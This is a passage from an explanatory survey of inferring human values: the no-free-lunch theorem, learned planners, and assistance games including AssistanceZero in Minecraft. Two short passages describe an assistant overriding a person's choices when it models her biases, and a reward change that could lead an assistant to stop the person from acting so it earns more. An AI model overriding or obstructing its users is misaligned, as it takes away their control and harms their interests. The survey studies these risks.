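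A small *c* can still matter a great deal, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. Twenty extra bits, about two or three typed characters, make it a million times less probable. If the correct pair were the shortest, Occam's razor might still pick it out from the three degenerate ones. Ruling out the sign-flipped pair would be harder, since describing a search for the lowest number takes no more bits than describing a search for the highest.

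Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the correct pair is not close to the shortest. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes the size of this effect, but the correct pair must also classify it as a mistake, and people disagree about what counts as one. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular split between bias and value would then contain information about whoever made it, which makes it longer than the policy alone. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much longer it is.

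Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the greedy planner and the zero reward function are both as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it allows combinations that use the first pair in some situations and the second in others.

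The argument poses a problem for inferring values that it doesn't pose for physics, though it seems to apply to both. "Laws" that ignore how the universe began and simply list its history would be only slightly longer than the real laws and starting conditions. Physicists can ignore this because both versions predict the same events. Someone observing a person to infer their values can't, because she means to separate the person's reward function from their planner and give it to a machine that plans differently.

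### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion, without a proof, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his "easy" version of the problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this version was far from solved.

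Christiano argues that making a model more accurate, the usual way to improve it, does not help separate a person's values from her mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of the commuter reproduces her driving, wrong turnings included. A machine can do better than she does only if it can identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so its performance depends mostly on its model of those mistakes. He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is built to maximise does not solve the problem either, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people want from a machine.

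Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. People do these fairly well, and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company.

A model of someone's mistakes also gives a machine a reason to overrule her. In a simple model, Armstrong and Mindermann find that a machine maximising an irrational person's reward function gains by overriding her choices, if only to make her better at pursuing that reward function. If the machine has wrongly separated her values from her biases, it will override choices she was right about.

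### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Stuart Russell has argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose the game he won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements, but their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's point that a description of how things are can't establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

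An experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), gives some evidence of what people assume when they infer preferences from choices. They gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of sweets, and asked them to rank the cards by how strongly the choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet alone over a bag of four others is stronger evidence than choosing a bag of four that includes it over a single other sweet. Of the 41 students left after excluding two outliers, 33 gave very similar rankings. A model that assumed softmax choice and applied Bayes' theorem predicted the average rankings with a typical error of 2.3 places.

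The students agreed less when the options were sets of electric shocks and the question was which shock the person found easiest to bear. With three outliers excluded, 29 of 39 students fell into four groups and the other ten fitted none. The study also didn't ask anyone to identify a mistake. It suggests that people begin by assuming others choose sensibly, but not that they agree about biases.

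People may share a false assumption about how rational others are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems with those of someone who always takes the gamble with the highest average payout, and found a correlation of only 0.48. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the highest-payout choices and only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to what people chose. Yet on the 47 choices between sweets, its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' rankings. It drew the same conclusions from other people's choices as people do, apparently because both expect people to be more rational than they are.

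Calling this an excess is itself a judgement about planners and rewards. Someone who takes £5 for certain over a 50% chance of £11 may be making a mistake, or she may value the first £5 more than the next £6. Liu and colleagues count the option with the highest average payout as the rational choice, so they assume she is making a mistake.

Armstrong has since come to see language models as a way round his own result, because they have learned people's normative assumptions from text. He told GPT-3, an early model, that Kasparov had moved his queen to d3 against Deep Blue, with $700,000 at stake, when d4 would have been better. When asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. Armstrong then changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, and GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. But the second prompt mentioned that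 Kasparov was trying to encourage her, which gave away much of the answer. Armstrong also warns that a model might use a phrase like "human flourishing" fluently without meaning what people mean by it. The results on gambles raise another worry, because a machine that learns to recognise mistakes from human writing may also learn people's wrong ideas about how people choose.

How a person reaches her decision is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. If she wants the money, she has relied on the odds and expects to win. If she is in love with Bob and wants him to win, she has relied on his confidence and expects to lose. The two explanations use exactly opposite reward functions but predict the same call. If her decision process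 were written as a program, an observer could see whether it estimates Bob's cards from the odds or from his confidence, as long as the names in the program mean what they seem to mean. The parts of a brain have no such names, so someone would first have to work out what they represent.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested how much could be learned from some fairly weak assumptions. They simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One simulated person planned optimally. Two discounted hyperbolically, but only one of them foresaw her own temptations. One looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that her moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Six more used the same planners with softmax noise added.

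The researchers used a neural network to model how the person plans. The network took a grid and a reward function and produced a policy, and the researchers could adjust the network, the reward function or both until the policy matched the person's. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar grids. In the first setting, they also knew her true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 grids. They trained the network on those grids, then used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In the second setting, they knew none of her rewards but assumed that she was close to optimal. They trained the network to copy an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

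The scores below are the share of the highest possible true reward that a perfect planner collects when it uses the inferred rewards.

| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
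| Planner started near optimal, then adjusted | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Planner and rewards learned from scratch | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner built for an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning both from scratch produced almost worthless rewards, as expected from the theorem. Yet this version predicted behaviour best, which illustrates Christiano's point about accuracy. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, against 64% for the version that started near optimal. The exact planner predicted only 26%, but the rewards it inferred were good enough to collect 98% of the maximum.

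Starting the planner near optimal raised the score from 3% to 86%, so even a weak assumption can help a lot. The case for learning biases is weaker than the averages suggest. For people whose choices had no noise, the learned planners did no better than the network that assumed optimal choice. Much of their advantage came from handling both noisy and noiseless people. They clearly learned something about bias with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the planner trained on known rewards scored about 99% and the softmax assumption scored about 76%.

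The network's approximations also hurt performance a lot. For people without noise, the exact planner beat both learned planners by about nine points, even though it was wrong about five of the six. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helped far less than using a neural network to do it hurt. That conclusion is too harsh for the noisy people, because the exact planner did badly on them. However, the paper reports no exact planner designed for noise, which would have been a stronger baseline.

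These experiments were all simulations, and real people may have different biases in different tasks. Researchers could plausibly know someone's true rewards in some tasks. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah about the work in 2020, pointed out that economists can pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth twice as much as one, however the person feels about money.

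Some recent methods model one part of the planner in detail instead of learning all of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) focuses on how attention affects people's plans. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own rationality parameter, so that a robot doesn't mistake inattention for indifference. For example, a commuter whose account pays the toll automatically may ignore the toll but still dislike paying it. The robot draws the demonstrator's attention to the features that her first demonstrations left unclear, then collects new demonstrations. The method assumes that her reward function stays the same between the two sets of demonstrations and that her pattern of attention changes. These are also normative assumptions, but they are easier to check than an assumption about how her whole mind works.

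*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) combines large pretrained models with planning to help robots learn from a few demonstrations. It describes what the demonstrator is trying to do as a Python program, which can include subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints. It tests each candidate program against a planner with limited rationality. Programs can express a much wider range of goals than a list drawn up in advance, but the researchers still choose the form of the planner.

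By the time of the interview, Shah had become less hopeful about his own approach. He told Filan he had started from the idea that a superintelligent machine would maximise some utility function, so everything depended on giving it the right one. He no longer believed this, and was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He had also come to think better of softmax choice, although under that model a systematic mistake still counts as something the person wanted. He now had more hope for assistants that read, ask questions and check their plans with the people they work for. If such an assistant had to plan a city, he expected that watching people would make up much less than a fifth of what it did.

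## The cooperative game between a person and an assistant

Plain IRL doesn't allow for an assistant that asks questions and checks its plans, as Shah hoped for, because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this problem in 2016. In their example, a robot should get a person her coffee rather than want coffee for itself, but it learns little from watching her make it efficiently. She would teach it more by explaining what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate, and it would learn more by asking what the button with the steam symbol does and trying to make a cup, even if the first one was undrinkable. In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, both players have a reason to do these things.

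### The rules of the game

A CIRL game, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and an assistant. It extends the MDP by giving each player a set of actions and adding a parameter, θ, that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. In the main example in the 2016 paper, an assistant helps a person make office supplies. In the first round, she makes a couple of items while the assistant watches. In the second, the assistant makes many more.

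| Part of the game | What it is | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The states of the world | How many paperclips and staples she owns, and which round it is |
| *A^H* | The person's actions | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| *A^R* | The assistant's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| *T* | The transition probabilities | The new items always join her stock |
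| Θ | The possible values of θ | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| *R* | The shared reward function | θ points for a paperclip, 1 − θ for a staple |
| *P*₀ | The prior over starting states and θ | She owns nothing, and every θ is equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so both rounds count in full |

The game starts with a random draw of the state and θ from *P*₀. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a^H*, *a^R*; θ). The assistant's policy can depend on every state and action so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ. Later versions change some of these rules. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the person move first in each round, so the assistant can respond at once. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi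 and colleagues, 2026) lets the assistant see the rewards but allows θ to change from round to round.

Neither player gets extra reward for teaching or learning. The person teaches only when the assistant's better help is worth more to her than what she gives up by teaching, and the assistant learns only because it can't help her well otherwise. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but an employee has goals of his own, whereas the assistant has the same goal as the person and just doesn't know θ.

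Both players also know the prior *P*₀. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this strange, since the person already knows what she wants, and suggested treating *P*₀ as the assistant's initial belief. That reading works, but the person still has to know that belief. Otherwise she can't predict what the assistant will conclude from her actions, so she can't choose actions that teach it what she wants.

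### What the assistant has to remember

Finding the best pair of policies for two players with private information is usually extremely hard, because each must track what the other may have seen and what the other believes about them. A CIRL game is easier because θ is the only private information, and the person learns it before play begins.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. In each round, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. In the office example, the rule might be "two staples if θ is below a third, one of each if it is between a third and two thirds, and two paperclips otherwise". The person knows θ, so she can use the rule to find her action.

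The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the decision-maker can't see part of the state. The hidden part is θ, so the POMDP has one state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. The best coordinator does exactly as well as the best pair of players. One reviewer thought the proof was wrong or unclear at the step where the assistant imitates the coordinator, because the coordinator also gives instructions to the person. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains this step in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The coordinator uses only information the players share, so each player can work out the coordinator's instructions and carry out their own part.

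In any POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the decision-maker's current belief about the hidden state. The assistant therefore needs to remember only the state of the world and the probability it assigns to each possible value of θ. The person's best action depends on θ and on those probabilities, because they determine what the assistant still has to learn.

The coordinator has few hidden states to consider but a great many actions. If θ could take only ten values in the office example, the coordinator would have 177,147 actions, each combining one of 3¹⁰ rules for the person with one of three actions for the assistant. Larger games need special algorithms. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, assuming a standard conjecture about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible reward in their repeated version of the game.

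The office example is an apprenticeship game, with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the assistant works alone. The assistant can't learn anything more about θ during deployment, so it only needs the policy with the highest reward averaged over its belief. Because the reward is a weighted sum with weights θ and 1 − θ, this is also the best policy for the average θ. The step applies Ramachandran and Amir's result about acting on the mean reward function. If the person follows the rule with thirds and makes two staples, the assistant believes θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/3, so it acts as if θ were 1/6 and makes 90 staples.

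### Paperclips and staples

Suppose θ is 0.49, so a staple is worth 0.51 points to the person and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignores the assistant, she makes two staples and earns 1.02 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert", meaning that she earns as much as she can on her own turn without considering what the assistant will learn from her choice.

An assistant that expects expert demonstrations infers from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. The mean of the remaining values is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 points and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the assistant makes 90 staples. Their actual value to her is 45.9 points, which brings the total to 46.92.

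She could make one of each instead, which earns her 1 point. The assistant expects an expert to do this only if θ is exactly 0.5, so it makes 50 of each, and the total is 51 points. She loses 0.02 points in her own round but gains 4.1 in the assistant's.

In effect she is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. The mixed batch is always worth 51 points, because θ and 1 − θ add up to one. It ties with the other two options when

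$$92(1-\theta) = 51 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446, \qquad 92\,\theta = 51 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \tfrac{51}{92} \approx 0.554$$

She should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert does so only at 0.5. If the assistant realises that she is choosing this way, it will interpret her actions differently but respond to them in the same way. If she makes two staples, the mean of θ is now 0.22, and the assistant's best response is still to make 90 staples. If she makes one of each, the mean is 0.5, and the mixed batch is still best. Neither player can do better by changing policy while the other's stays the same.

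The example shows that teaching can help, but the gain here is small. She departs from the expert demonstration for only 11% of the values of θ. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 points to 69.27. Even an assistant that knew θ from the start would raise it only to 69.28.

What matters more is what the example implies about IRL. Inferring θ as if the person were an expert, and then acting on the mean, is the assistant's best reply to someone who ignores it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that many IRL algorithms fit this description. Softmax choice and maximum entropy make her a noisy expert instead of a perfect one, but she still isn't trying to tell the assistant anything. Yet ignoring the assistant is not always her best reply to IRL. In symbols, if π^E is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best reply to π, there are games in which

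$$\mathrm{br}\big(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)\big) \neq \pi^E$$

Building plain IRL into an assistant therefore gives its users a reason to violate the assumption that they behave like experts, which IRL depends on. They will depart further from expert behaviour as they better understand how the assistant learns.

This is a form of misspecification, although it does no harm in the office. When the person with θ = 0.49 makes one of each, the assistant wrongly becomes certain that θ is exactly 0.5, but it still makes the right batch. The false certainty could matter later if someone gave the assistant a machine with different trade-offs. An assistant that knew she was teaching would still be unsure about θ, so it would have a reason to ask.

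### Teaching on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid to test whether teaching helps in a larger problem. The person steers the robot for the first half of the time, starting from the middle of the grid. The robot then restarts on a random square and moves on its own. A square's reward depends on how close it is to each of several landmarks, and θ gives each landmark a positive or negative weight. The robot knows where the landmarks are and infers the weights by maximum entropy IRL.

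The simulated expert heads straight for the best square and stays there. The robot learns where that square is but little about the rest of the map. To produce a more instructive demonstration, the researchers used the fact that this kind of IRL matches feature totals, here the total closeness to each landmark along the way. They had the person choose the trajectory τ that maximises

$$\theta \cdot f(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert f_\theta - f(\tau)\rVert^2$$

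The first term is the reward she collects along the way. In the second term, *f*(τ) gives the feature totals of her trajectory, and *f*_θ gives the average totals the robot would expect from someone with her weights. The closer the two are, the more likely the robot is to infer the right weights. η sets how much reward she will give up to bring them closer. On a map with two good areas, she visits both under this rule.

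The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen settings of θ, with either 3 or 10 features. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages for two measures, and lower is better on both.

| Measure | Features | Expert demonstration | Instructive demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret | 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 3 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
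| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 10 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 3 features, the instructive demonstration almost eliminated the regret and made the robot's estimate of her rewards much more accurate. With 10 features, it cut the regret by nearly three quarters but barely improved the estimate. The robot learned to do well on this map without learning much more about what she wanted. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship method had the same limitation.

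A further experiment varied how rational the robot expected the person to be, using a parameter that works like β. A robot that expects her to move at random learns nothing from her. One that expects perfection also has trouble, because many different weights lead to the same perfect route and she can't show it which are hers. Regret was lowest when the robot expected something in between. Chan and colleagues found that some real biases make a person easier to learn from. In this experiment the person makes no mistakes, but the robot learns more when it allows for them. If it thinks she might wander, it can infer how much she likes each area from how long she spends there.

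One reviewer objected that the paper had no experiment with real data. The simulated teacher also knew exactly how the robot would interpret her, which a real user wouldn't. Another reviewer asked whether the result might come from showing the robot only one trajectory. This is a reasonable suspicion, since an expert who started from several squares might well have visited both good areas.

Work on a related game suggests that variety does matter, and that the assistant can create it. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, simulated a person steering a cart through a grid of locked doors towards three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. Only she knows where the rewards are. The assistant can open two doors at a time. Before each attempt, it commits to a policy for opening them, which in effect builds her a new maze.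 She takes the best route without trying to teach the assistant anything. After a few mazes, the assistant lost much less reward than one that had seen only her response to the first maze. When she sometimes made mistakes, repeated demonstrations in one maze did help, but new mazes helped considerably more.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also prove that if rewards depend only on the state and the assistant could set the transition probabilities freely, the person's optimal policy in a single well-chosen environment would reveal her reward function up to scale and an added constant. Optimal behaviour usually reveals far less, and they acknowledge that no ordinary assistant has so much control. An assistant that controls only some doors in a maze has to learn over several attempts, and may have to choose a maze that is less useful now but more informative.

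### Signals between equals

The office example works only because the person and the assistant can take different actions. If both had the same three options, the assistant could copy whatever the person made, and teaching would not improve on that. But teaching can also help when the players have the same abilities, if they have to share a job instead of doing it one after the other.

Hadfield-Menell describes a cooking game in which the person wants either a sandwich, made from two pieces of bread and one of meat, or a soup, made from one bread, one meat and two tomatoes. In each round, each player prepares one ingredient or does nothing. The assistant can start with the meat, since both recipes need it. If the person ignores the assistant, she starts with any ingredient in her recipe, chosen at random. Starting with tomatoes would mean she wants soup, but starting with bread would raise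 the probability of a sandwich only from 50% to 60%, and the assistant might then spoil the meal.

In the best pair of policies, the person starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time if she were cooking alone, but with the assistant's help it doesn't delay the meal, because two cooks need two rounds to prepare three ingredients anyway. The assistant knows she would have started with tomatoes if she wanted soup, so when she waits, it correctly infers that she wants a sandwich. In simulations with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the cooperative approach always produced the right meal, while the IRL approach failed up to half the time.

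An assistant that treats everything the person does as an expert demonstration can also leave the person unable to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a block-stacking game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the assistant will each add one more. The person wants either a "wide" shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, with one at the side and one on top. The assistant initially assigns probability *b* to the wide shape.

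Suppose she wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. An expert who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this. An expert who wanted the tall one could place either block first, and so would do it half the time. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 1/4, this is only 0.4. The assistant still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. If *b* is below 1/3, she can't get the wide shape whatever she does. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake.

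The assistant can resolve this by considering how she would choose if she expected it to reason like this. If she wanted the tall shape, she would do better to put her block on top, which leaves no doubt, than at the side, which might make the assistant hesitate. A block at the side must therefore mean that she wants the wide shape, so the assistant adds another beside it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible result from any starting belief, in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Their result doesn't cover the office example, because three actions can't distinguish all the values of θ.

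Under the new reading, the assistant will build the wide shape if she wants the tall one but happens to put her block at the side first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this assistant is still the better partner, because she can always get the shape she wants by picking the right action. To do that, she has to know how the assistant will interpret her action.

The game does not guarantee that the two players will settle on the same interpretation of the person's actions. In an example from Hadfield-Menell, the person shows an assistant how to cross lava-free ground, and the assistant later has to decide whether to enter an area with lava. She is equally likely to like or dislike lava. Two routes across the first piece of ground are equally good. If she picks one at random and the assistant later guesses, neither can improve the result by changing policy alone, so they may be stuck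 guessing. They would do better if one route meant "I like lava" and the other meant "I don't". The opposite code would work just as well, but if each player used a different code, the assistant would choose wrongly every time. Hadfield-Menell concludes that computing the best pair of policies does not really solve the game, because a designer can program only the assistant.

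## How assistance games are solved

A designer who can program only the assistant must make it choose well while it is unsure what the person wants. The assistant also needs a model of how the person acts, to interpret her past actions and predict how she will respond to its help.

The first problem is hard because the assistant has to plan over beliefs as well as states of the world. A belief about ten possible goals is a list of ten probabilities. Rounding each one to the nearest 10% still leaves 92,378 possible beliefs, and rounding to the nearest 5% leaves about ten million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a POMDP, but *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) points out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which makes them at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder.

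### Ignoring choices the person would never make

The reduction also added a difficulty of its own, because the number of rules the coordinator can give the person grows exponentially with the number of goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an algorithm can skip nearly all of them. It plans backwards from the last round, so when it reaches the person's choice in an earlier round, it already has a plan for how the assistant will reply to each of her actions. Since she knows her own goal, the algorithm can work out what each action would earn her and keep only the best:

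$$V_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, V_{\sigma(a^H)}(s')$$

Here σ is the assistant's plan, *a^R* is the plan's first action, and σ(*a^H*) is the rest of the plan if the human takes action *a^H*. The state *s* includes the human's goal.

In the office example, the assistant has 27 plans, because it has three possible replies to each of her three actions. For each plan and each value of θ, the algorithm works out the total for each of her actions and keeps the highest. With ten possible values of θ, it computes 27 × 10 × 3 = 810 totals, whereas the coordinator had 177,147 actions to consider.

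Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut still finds the best pair of policies. They tested it on the cooking game with two ingredients. With three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs took 0.16 seconds. Their method can also handle a person who makes mistakes, by averaging over her actions instead of taking the best one. This works with any behavioural model in which her action probabilities depend on these totals, including softmax choice.

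### Teaching and expecting to be taught

Fisac and colleagues had already combined softmax choice with the game a year earlier. In ordinary IRL, the value of the person's action depends on the state and her goal. In their model it also depends on the assistant's current belief *b*, because an action that corrects a wrong belief will get her better help:

$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

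The assistant uses the same formula in Bayes' theorem to update its belief. This is circular, since the value of the person's action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the value. Fisac and colleagues look for a solution in which the values and interpretations are consistent with each other, again working backwards from the end. They call the person's behaviour pedagogic, because she considers what her actions will teach, and the assistant's pragmatic, because it interprets her actions with this in mind.

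As in the earlier cooking game, a person can signal what she wants by doing nothing, and here this corrects the assistant's wrong belief. In one simulation, a pragmatic assistant that expects the person to want salad switches to soup when she waits instead of adding spinach. Given the same actions, an assistant using standard IRL fails to complete the recipe.

With four recipes, the two approaches succeeded this often:

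| How rational the person is | Standard IRL | Pedagogic person and pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 her actions are so noisy that interpreting them cleverly hardly helps. The other rows show large gains, but in these simulations the person behaves exactly as the assistant's model predicts. In a similar test by Malik and colleagues, success fell from over 90% to about 70% when the person acted rationally but did not try to teach, and to about 40% when she did not try to teach and also made mistakes.

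### When one step is enough

In some games, such as the block-stacking example, the assistant doesn't have to plan over beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac published an algorithm for such games in July 2026. It starts with an expert who ignores the assistant, then works out how a plain IRL assistant would respond to her. Next it finds the person's best action given that response, and finally the assistant's best interpretation of that action.

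The second step works only if the imagined assistant is slightly unreliable. Suppose each correct block earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, and the assistant initially gives the wide shape a probability of 1/4. If the imagined assistant always takes the action it thinks best, it builds the tall shape whatever she does. Someone who wants the wide shape then scores zero with either placement and has no reason to choose one over the other. If the imagined assistant is instead a softmax chooser with β = 1, her expected scores are as follows:

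| What she wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has a different best action, so the real assistant can tell from her action which shape she wants. Starting from the expert also helps the two players settle on the same code, because both can work out what an expert would do alone.

The algorithm's running time is proportional to the product of the number of goals and each player's number of actions, which makes it about as fast as planning with the goal already known. The algorithm also checks that every goal has its own signal and that signalling doesn't reduce the reward. It can't solve the game if one action is best for several goals, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such cases to future work.

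### A guarantee for repeated games

Also in July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied games with many short rounds. In each round, the person has a goal and acts, the assistant replies, and both see the reward. The limit of about 63% described earlier is exactly 1 − 1/*e*, and they also give efficient algorithms that approach it.

The assistant's policy works like a menu, in which each action the person can take orders one reply. She picks whichever item suits her goal in that round. Adding an item never makes the best choice worse, but it helps less when the menu is already long, because other items already serve many of her goals. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient methods for maximising such functions guarantee a 1 − 1/*e* share of the best possible value. Over *T* rounds, the shortfall from that share is

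$$\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\Big) \max_{\pi^H,\, \pi^A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H, \pi^A) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where *r_t* is the reward in round *t*. With their first pair of algorithms, this total grows roughly as *T* to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of her actions stand for assistant policies, it takes only about four times as many.

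The guarantee holds only if the person also follows an algorithm, computing her policy from all her past goals and changing it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Few users would do this, so the result mostly shows what two well-programmed players could achieve.

### Building houses in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took on a much larger game without trying to solve it exactly. Their game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each can move, place a block or break one, which gives over 20,000 possible actions. They both gain a point for each correct placement or break and lose a point for each incorrect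 one.

Laidlaw and colleagues make the problem manageable by fixing a model of the person and looking for the assistant's best response to it. This turns the game into a POMDP with the assistant as the only decision-maker, but the assistant still needs a way to solve that POMDP.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. The first version built none of the house. Placing a block that is right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. At first the assistant can't predict the house, so nearly everything it tries loses points. The reward also depends on what the person does, which makes it harder to tell which of the assistant's actions helped. They believe that PPO therefore learns to do almost nothing before it can learn to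 infer the plan.

The best version of PPO built 7% of the house after several changes, including rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward change means the method no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the plan separately from learning what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates the results of different sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward and the next state after each move. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the hidden goal and the next state depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

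- the actions that look promising
- the total reward it expects from here
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next

The search samples the person's next action from the fourth output and uses the third to estimate the reward:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

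Here *h* is the history so far, *h'* is the history after both have acted, and θ is the plan of the house. If the network predicts a 70% chance that a position should hold a plank, placing one there has an estimated reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network doesn't have to list all 10⁴⁰⁰ plans, because it predicts each position separately.

The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated games with houses that the assistant had not seen in training. All the games use the same model of the person.

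| Assistant | House completed | Built by the assistant | Blocks the person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | – | 200 |
| First version of PPO | 72% | 0% | 203 |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 7% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 27% | 158 |

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during the game. But it depended heavily on memory of what had happened earlier, and without it the assistant placed slightly more wrong blocks than right ones.

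### Modelling the builder

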